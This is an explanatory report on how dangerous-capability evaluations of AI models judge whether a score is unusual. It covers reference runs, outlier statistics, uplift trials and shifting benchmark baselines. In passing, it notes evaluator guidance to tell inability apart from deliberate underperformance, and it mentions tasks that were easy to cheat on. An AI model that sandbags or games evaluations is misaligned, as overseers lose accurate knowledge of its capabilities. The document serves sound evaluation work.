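Forecasting an unseen extreme requires a score that rises before the capability appears. If 99 models all have a success rate of zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. A model's probability of giving the correct answer might work better, but it rose abruptly in the runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied. Models that are close to learning a skill may therefore score the same as models that are far from it.

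The forecast would also need many runs. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 queries so that the ten highest scores would come from the top tenth. With only ten training runs, the ten highest scores include every run, so a line fitted to them describes ordinary models instead of the tail. Each model would also need enough tests to separate ability from luck. For example, a line fitted to the ten highest scores of Jordan's image classifiers would mostly have forecast luck.

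Even a hundred runs could miss a rare cluster, and a straight-line extrapolation from them would then underestimate the tail. This case matters most if rare training runs differ in kind from ordinary ones.

Neither Jones and colleagues nor Singh and Singh attempt such a forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum trained up to 30 seeds per method, but used them to average the errors of forecasts made within each model. They regard it as an open question how the shape of a model's tail depends on its size, training data and post-training.

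Researchers could test the idea on existing small models. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers at each of several sizes to do addition. At a size where only a few runs succeed, researchers could fit a line to the ten highest scores among 100 of the models and use it to forecast the highest score among the other 100. This would hardly test long-range extrapolation, but it would show whether the scores of unsuccessful runs help predict the successful ones.

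## Which runs to compare a new model with

Whether a model's score counts as unusual can depend on which models it is compared with. A developer's most capable model to date may be typical of its training recipe, because the recipe has improved since earlier releases. Another model may score no higher than last year's models and still be a one-in-a-hundred outcome, because its recipe normally produces weaker ones.

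| Reference set | Question | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs of the same recipe | Was this model lucky for its recipe? | Whether the recipe itself is unusual |
| Copies of the model with some layers reset and retrained | Does chance affect whether a model learns a given skill? | Luck in the pretraining that all the copies share |
| Repeated post-training of one base model | Was the post-training lucky? | The same shared luck |
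| Neighbouring checkpoints | Did ability change suddenly during training? | How other training runs would have turned out |
| Smaller models built the same way | Is the model better than its size predicts? | Skills that only larger models can learn |
| Earlier or rival models | Is it more capable than existing models? | Whether the gain came from luck or a better recipe |
| People without the model's help | Does it let people do things they otherwise couldn't? | How it compares with other training runs |

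Fully retraining a model with new seeds is the most direct way to test how much a result depends on luck. Van der Wal and colleagues used software that shuffled documents before packing them into fixed-length training sequences, so each new seed changed the contents of the sequences as well as their order.

Large reference sets are practical when the models are very small. Each addition model that Zhao and colleagues trained could finish within six hours on one GPU, so 200 of them needed at most 1,200 GPU-hours, or 50 days on a single GPU. For Qwen, the researchers saved compute by using partial reinitialisation, which means resetting the last layers and training further, but they had too little training data to restore the model's original MMLU score. The original would probably beat all 80 retrained copies even if it were a typical run, so an evaluator can fairly compare the copies with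 one another but not with the original.

Repeating only the post-training avoids that problem, but all the versions then share the same pretraining, and Chang and colleagues found that most of the variation in safety failures came from pretraining.

Checkpoints are even easier to get, since training produces them anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that some developers are trying to assess one checkpoint and then use automated metrics to confirm that later versions stay within acceptable bounds, but it considers these techniques not yet reliable. A later version also isn't always stronger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews developers' safety reports, notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one.

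Researchers also use small models to predict how a larger one will perform, but small models can behave differently from large ones. In PolyPythias, accuracy fell partway through training at the four smaller sizes but not at 410 million parameters.

### When runs are exchangeable

The simplest way to judge a new run is to ask how often an ordinary run would rank as high. To calculate this, an evaluator has to assume that the new run and the reference runs are exchangeable, so that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Formally, if the scores are $Y_1, \ldots, Y_{n+1}$, then for every way $\pi$ of rearranging the labels,

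$$(Y_1, \ldots, Y_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Y_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, Y_{\pi(n+1)}),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as".

Exchangeable runs need not be independent. Ten post-trained versions of one base model share the chance effects of that model's training, so their scores are correlated, but there is no reason to expect the third version to score higher than the eighth.

Fully retrained runs are exchangeable if they differ only in their seeds, the evaluator tests them all in the same way, and the developer did not pick the new run for its score. If a developer post-trains a model five times and releases the highest-scoring version, that version will outscore all ten fresh repetitions a third of the time, because the highest of the fifteen scores is equally likely to come from any of the fifteen runs. A version picked at random would do so one time in eleven.

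Neighbouring checkpoints are not exchangeable because each has had more training than the one before. Smaller models are not exchangeable with the new model because size affects ability. Earlier models differ in their data, methods and computing power, usually in ways that favour the newer model. If each generation were better than the last by one standard deviation of the random variation between training runs, the newest of eleven generations would score highest about 73% of the time, compared with 9% if the models were exchangeable.

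An evaluator can make two groups of people exchangeable by randomly assigning each person to work with or without a model. If the model has no effect, the groups' results will differ only by chance.

### What ten reference runs can establish

If a new run is exchangeable with $n$ reference runs and there are no ties, each of the $n+1$ runs has the same chance of ranking highest. The probability that the new run does so by luck is therefore

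$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If a new run is no different from the reference runs, its chance of scoring above all of them is 9% with ten reference runs, 5% with nineteen and 1% with ninety-nine. With only ten, a test that uses only ranks cannot give a p-value below the usual 5% level, however far the new run scores above the others.

Testing many skills makes a false alarm more likely. If an evaluator compares a model with ten reference runs on 20 benchmarks, and luck on each benchmark is independent, an ordinary model has an 85% chance of ranking first on at least one.

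To use the size of the margin, an evaluator must assume something about the shape of the distribution. If scores are normally distributed, a new run will land at least three sample standard deviations above the mean of ten reference runs about 0.9% of the time. The familiar figure of 0.13% is too low because ten runs give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation. If the recipe produces two clusters of models, neither figure applies.

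A different limit arises when an evaluator searches for outliers within a single set and includes the suspect run in the mean and standard deviation, as in PolyPythias. Take nine runs that score 0 and one that scores $d$. The mean is $0.1d$, and the sample standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9(0.1d)^2 + (0.9d)^2}{9}} \approx 0.316d.$$

The outlier's z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, is $0.9d/0.316d$, or about 2.85. The result is the same whether $d$ is 10 points or 10,000, and any variation among the other nine scores would only lower it. In general, the highest possible z-score in a set of $N$ runs is $(N-1)/\sqrt{N}$. A rule that flags runs more than three standard deviations from the mean therefore can't flag anything in a set of ten or fewer runs.

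The PolyPythias rule of two standard deviations can work with ten runs, but it is stricter than it sounds. A run must be more than about 2.9 standard deviations from the mean of the other nine to exceed it, using the standard deviation of those nine. One exceptional run can also keep the rule from flagging another. If two of ten runs are equally far above eight identical ones, each has a z-score of only 1.9, and the rule flags neither. Leaving the suspect run out of the mean and standard deviation removes the ceiling of 2.85 on its z-score, but it doesn't solve the problem of two exceptional runs, since each remains in the other's reference set.

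### How developers compare models in practice

Developers of frontier models mostly compare a new model with earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment and describes two ways it can show that a model's risk is acceptable. The new model may be less capable than one the developer already considers safe without special safeguards. Or it may be about as capable as a model that safeguards have made safe, provided the new model gets similar safeguards.

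These assessments rely mainly on automated benchmarks and can take only days. For a fair comparison, the Forum recommends prompting both models the same way, checking that the test questions did not leak into the training data, and distinguishing inability from refusal or deliberate underperformance. If the new model scores higher than every reference model, the next step depends on how close it might be to a dangerous threshold. A modest gain may be acceptable far below the threshold, but not near it. Many developers may also decide in advance what size of gain would trigger a fuller assessment.

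A relative assessment can have a reference set of only one model. If two models came from the same recipe, the newer would score below the older half the time by chance. Using several benchmarks makes the comparison more reliable only if chance affects the models' scores differently on each benchmark. Chance variation in a single training run could raise or lower all of a model's scores together.

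Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show both kinds of argument. The *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) calls the model the most capable in the Sonnet line but says that it does not advance the frontier set by Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) mainly compares the model with Claude Mythos 5.1, which has similar ability. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic also placed Opus 5.5 below that threshold and released it with biological safeguards it already used on other models.

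In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz describes a similar case, in which verdicts about Mythos were carried over to Opus 5, and finds this reasonable. But he objects that the autonomy tests are saturated. Models already score near the maximum, so two models can look equally capable even if one is more capable than the other.

Another option is to compare a new model with a trend. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored far higher than Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. It also scored the model on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, part of an online guide to the system card, this version covers about 300 models. Anthropic fitted one straight line to scores before a chosen breakpoint in time and another to scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. *Overview*,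 from the same guide, gives ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

An invented example shows how much the breakpoint matters. Three models score 100, 106 and 112 at months 0, 6 and 12, a steady gain of one point a month. A fourth scores 118 at month 14, four points above the trend, and this model alone causes the bend. With the breakpoint at month 12, the later slope is three points a month and the ratio is 3. With the breakpoint at month 6, the best-fit line through the last three models rises about 1.4 points a month, so the ratio is only 1.4.

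Anthropic attributes the bend at Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers, not to AI speeding up its own development. A lucky training run could also put a model above the trend, and the index doesn't show whether luck or a better method was responsible. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. That estimate is useful to a company deciding how soon to improve its defences, but, like the index, it doesn't show whether a second training run would have done as well.

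OpenAI also combines thresholds with an index. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical levels of biological capability, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) covers the company's own version of the Epoch index.

A comparison with earlier models still needs a cut-off. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's biology results for Mythos 5.2 were modestly better than before, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed the next threshold. The objection is fair, because evaluators who haven't fixed that result in advance can call any modest improvement acceptable. The Forum offers no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning.

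### Comparing people with and without a model

A model can outscore all its predecessors without letting anyone do anything new. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore argue that evaluators should measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do with ordinary tools. They recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether people contributed anything or merely passed on its answers. The main measure is the uplift ratio,

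$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with the model. If people have no chance of success without the model, $U$ is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning of an entirely new capability. But a small control group can have no successes even when success without the model is possible. If only one person succeeds, and that person had the model, the observed ratio is infinite. With groups of equal size, there would be a 50% chance of that person being in the model group even if the model made no difference.

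Evaluators sometimes estimate the human baseline instead of measuring it. In the biology results that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, and that the work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4. These estimates suggest growing uplift, but nobody tested them by doing the work without the models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial with a measured baseline. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three laboratory tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed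 it.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people in the trial completed the sequence. With one more success in the model group and one fewer in the other, the ratio would have been 1.23, and models would have appeared to help. The baseline is also uncertain, since five successes in 76 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 15%.

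Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters also predicted rates that were too high, at 12% and 27%. The researchers calculate that, at the baseline they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

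Detecting a larger effect takes fewer people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. With a 6.6% baseline, that would take about 55 people per group. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold uplift for these novices with these models, but it can't rule out a doubling.

Partial progress gave the researchers more data. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks in the trial estimated an uplift ratio of 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could enable, partly because newer models and better tools may help more. The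 trial also compares groups of people using several models, so it does not measure how much uplift varies between training runs.

Repeating such a trial for every release would be slow. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores by fitting a regression to earlier trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. That could work once there are many precise trials. At present, the regression would be fitted to results like 0.79, which is consistent with anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling.

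### Separating luck from progress

Supporters of a narrow reference set want to compare a model only with other runs of its own recipe, because any difference then comes from chance. Supporters of a broad one accept earlier or rival models, because those already exist. The difference between a new model's score and an old one's is

$$Y_{\text{new}} - Y_{\text{old}} = (\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}) + (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}) + e,$$

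where each $\mu$ is a recipe's average, each $b$ is the luck of one training run, and $e$ is the error from testing. A narrow reference set removes the first bracket. With a broad one and a single run of each recipe, an evaluator can't separate the two brackets, even with unlimited testing.

If luck in training gives scores a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the difference between the scores of two models trained with equally good recipes has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The new model would then beat the old one by at least 5 points about 12% of the time, even if the tests had no error.

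When a developer is deciding whether to release a finished model, it matters little whether the model's ability came from the training recipe or from luck. Comparing the model with existing models or unaided people is more useful than paying to retrain it several times. Luck matters when the developer wants to know whether retraining would produce the same capability, or whether a competitor with a similar recipe is likely to have it already. Answering those questions directly requires repeated runs of the recipe.

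A developer could combine the approaches by training many small models, measuring how much their scores vary, and using that to judge how much of a gain between large models might be luck. This assumes that scores vary by a similar amount at both sizes, which may be badly wrong for a skill that only models above a certain size can learn. Zhao and colleagues' smallest addition models all failed, so a developer who used them as a guide would conclude that luck made no difference, even though it determined which of the larger models succeeded.

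### What a comparison should specify

To interpret a claim that a model is exceptional, readers need to know how the evaluator built the comparison. The table lists the minimum information they need, with an invented example.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| What stays fixed | Architecture, data, training settings and length; test tasks, prompts, tools and token budget |
| What varies | Seeds for starting weights, data order and post-training |
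| How many runs | 19 reference training runs and one new one, each with 40 attempts at every task |
| Which score | Average success rate of the final checkpoint over 200 tasks |
| Which threshold | Investigate if the new run ranks first; add safeguards if its success rate exceeds 25% |

The two thresholds in the example serve different purposes. An ordinary run would rank first 5% of the time, so ranking first is a reason to investigate whether the run is unusual. A new model that exceeds the 25% limit needs safeguards even if all twenty runs exceed it and the model is therefore ordinary.

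The evaluator should settle these details before seeing the new model's score, because choosing the reference set afterwards can often make the same model look either ordinary or extreme. The Frontier Model Forum notes that writing down the whole plan in advance is sometimes undesirable, because flaws in a test often show up only while it is running. An evaluator who has to change the plan can publish the original plan, the reason for the change and the results under both versions.

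## How comparison baselines shift over time

Even a carefully chosen baseline can change later, so a score that looks extreme in one year's comparison can look ordinary in the next. Suppose 20 models average 60 on a test, with a standard deviation of 4, and a new model scores 70. That score is (70 − 60)/4, or 2.5, standard deviations above the mean. If scores are normally distributed, about 1 model in 160 would score at least that high.

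Developers then release 16 more models, which average 69 with the same standard deviation of 4. The 36 models have a mean of 64, and their standard deviation rises to 6 because the set now contains two groups whose means are nine points apart. The score of 70 is now only 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, since (70 − 64)/6 = 1.0, and about 1 model in 6 would score at least that high.

Four common causes of shifts in comparison baselines are new models, corrections to the test or its answers, changes to the testing setup, and changes to the statistical model that turns results into a score.

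### Time horizons and their unstable upper end

Several of the best-documented revisions concern time horizons, a measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that typically take skilled people two hours. The horizon is not how long the model can work on its own, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations.

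METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If a task takes people time $t$, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. AISI often reports the 80% horizon instead, which is shorter.

The estimate is least certain for the best models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the edition of the test released in January 2026, which has 228 tasks. Only 31 would take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. It estimated the times for the other 26, and later found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, so a task labelled 16 hours might take four.

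A few task results can substantially change a top model's estimated time horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the total, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on five public research-engineering tasks.

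### New models in the comparison

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. Over a year, task length grows 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. A model that completes tasks six times as long as the previous year's leader could would be at about twice the length expected from the November estimate, but almost exactly at the length expected from the February one.

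When AISI left out any single model, the newer estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that no one model was responsible for the trend. But this check covers only models already in the comparison. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

The test was also too easy to measure the size of the jump well. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Because the models almost never failed the longest tasks, the results gave little evidence of where either model's success rate would start to fall.

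Including unreleased models can also change a comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, which compared the company's recent rate of progress with its earlier rate. Anthropic had published a ratio of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, an ordinary rate afterwards would look like an acceleration.

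### Corrections to the test

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's mathematics problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

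Nineteen of those changes were in Tier 4, the hardest part, which originally had 50 problems. If all 19 errors had caused the grader to reject correct answers, a model that could solve every problem would have scored 62% on the old version. A model that could solve half of them would have scored 31% on the old version and 50% on the corrected one. Comparing an old model's uncorrected score with a new model's corrected score could therefore show a 19-point gain even if the two models were equally able. The real distortion was probably smaller, since some errors may not have affected the grading.

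Scores on FrontierMath rose after its errors were corrected, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. A claim that a model ranks first is therefore fairly likely to still hold after this kind of correction, but a claim that it scores above 60% may not.

METR also changed the test in its January 2026 edition. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, some of which had been confusing or easy to cheat on. The estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for an early GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to random variation between runs.

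Mixing editions can exaggerate a difference between models. GPT-5's horizon was 1.6 times as long as Claude Opus 4's in the old edition and 2.1 times as long in the new one. Comparing GPT-5's new figure with Opus 4's old one would give a ratio of 2.5, higher than in either edition.

### Changes to the testing setup

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. A harness, the software that connects the model to the game, determines what the model can remember from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

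| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and the maximum reasoning setting.

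Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same mistake in its coverage. When both models used the same harness, Astra's lead was 55 points instead of 92. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already shown that Sol's score depended on the setup. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

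ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what a determined user could get from the model.

### Changes to the statistical model

In March 2026, METR changed its published time horizons without running new tests. It removed a penalty from its fitting procedure that had made each curve shallower than the data implied. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that this cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so a horizon of 15 hours could become 12.

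The slope matters so much because the best models succeed on most of the tasks. The point where their success rate falls to 50% is therefore near the end of the data or beyond it. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. Solving the curve for the horizon gives

$$h = 2 \times 4^{1/\beta} \text{ hours}.$$

The horizon is 8 hours if $\beta$ is 1 and 11.3 hours if $\beta$ is 0.8, although the success rate on two-hour tasks is the same in both cases.

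When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The real failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and removing them made the curve steeper.

Fitting other reasonable curves reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. Most of the resulting estimates stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. An evaluator still needs to check that two editions used the same method before treating a 20% gain between them as progress.

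### What it takes to restore a comparison

The amount of work depends on what changed.

| Change | How to make old and new results comparable | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Recalculate the baseline with and without them | A list of the models in each edition |
| Corrected answers | Grade the old responses again | The models' saved responses |
| New questions or a new testing setup | Run the old models again | Access to the old models |
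| New statistical model | Fit all the old results again | The result of every attempt |

Evaluators need to rerun old models only when an evaluation adds new questions or uses a new setup. They can adjust for other changes with little work if they have kept their records, which is a good reason to save individual responses as well as scores.

### Freezing the baseline

A simple way to prevent drift is to keep the models, tasks and setup fixed. AISI does this in part by keeping the same token limit for its cyber time horizons so that it can compare results over time, although results under that limit understate what current models can do.

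Freezing the baseline is especially useful for safety thresholds. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline. With the 20 original models in the invented example, the threshold is 70. After the 16 newer models join, it rises to 64 + 2.5 × 6, or 79. The developer could then release a model that scores 75 without the extra safeguards, even though nobody has shown that a model with that score is any safer than before. If the threshold represents a level of danger, it should stay at 70 unless there is a separate reason to move it.

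The main objection to a frozen baseline is that it becomes outdated. Half of the 16 newer models would be at least 2.25 standard deviations above the original mean, so an unusual result would soon show only that a model is recent. A fixed setup can also distort the trend. For models from the past year, AISI found that the cyber trend was about 60% steeper with a larger token budget, because newer models made better use of it. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time from 4 months to 2.5.

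Tests also saturate quickly. METR doubled the number of long tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded set as nearly saturated. In November, METR added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks with less clear-cut answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

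The objection holds for tests that models have nearly mastered, because no choice of baseline can recover differences that the test no longer detects. It is weaker when scores still have room to rise, because an evaluator can then keep the frozen baseline for the threshold and use a second, current baseline to judge whether a model is unusual for its time.

### Running old models again

Rerunning old models on the new test gives the cleanest comparison, but it isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its previous edition. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some very old ones would have needed major changes to the software that let them use tools. METR also skipped models that had been far behind the leaders when they came out.

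Testing the same models under old and new conditions can show what caused a change in scores. METR changed its testing software and its tasks at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. With the new software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Two of the five models scored significantly higher with the old software. But when METR ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, their horizons were almost the same, which supports its view that the software explained only a small part of the revision.

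Evaluators can test a model before its developer withdraws it. METR ran its new tasks on two models that were about to be withdrawn, though it had to use the old software. For the oldest models, it carried over the previous estimates and joined them to the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both editions.

Both calculations use the same figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which makes their agreement less reassuring. METR did not re-estimate those models, but when it re-estimated two versions of GPT-4, their figures fell by 35% and 57%. If the older models' figures would have fallen too, the long-run trend is steeper than the joined series suggests. For the period from 2023 onwards, where METR had estimates from both editions, the doubling time fell from 165 days in the earlier edition to 131 days in the later one.

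### Publishing both editions

Evaluators can at least keep superseded results available. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page includes both editions of its estimates, along with the analysis code and raw data. Epoch still provides the original version of FrontierMath and has calculated corrected scores for some older models. ARC Prize has decided to report and label results from both harnesses.

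This takes little effort and lets readers check how much a conclusion depends on the edition. But people can easily drop the labels when they repeat a score, as they did with Astra's. Developers could also quote whichever edition suits them, unless evaluators name the main one in advance.

### Including the baseline's own uncertainty

A baseline is an estimate, so any claim about how extreme a new score is should account for the baseline's uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, did this for the human completion times used to calculate METR's time horizons. METR's calculation treats each time as exactly known, although some come from a few people and others are guesses. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

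Systematic errors mattered much more. If all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, but METR's rough correction for noisy task times lowers the leading models' horizons by about 30%, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

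Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because multiplying every model's horizon by the same number leaves the ratios between them unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change those ratios, and could arise if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR. For now, claims about how fast horizons are growing seem safer than claims that a particular model has passed, say, 16 hours.

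For a baseline of $n$ models with sample mean $\bar{y}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual way to allow for uncertainty in both is to calculate

$$T = \frac{y_{\text{new}}-\bar{y}}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}$$

and compare it with a t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. In the invented example, this raises the chance of a score of 70 or more from 0.6% to about 1.2% with the original 20 models. With all 36, the chance is about 17%.

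The correction is worth making, but its effect is tiny compared with that of adding the 16 newer models. The formula assumes that the new model comes from the same distribution as the baseline, so it doesn't account for later changes in which models belong in the baseline. An evaluator could report that a score of 70 is rare among the original 20 models and fairly common once the 16 newer ones are included. This would be more informative than averaging the two results to get 9%, which describes neither baseline.
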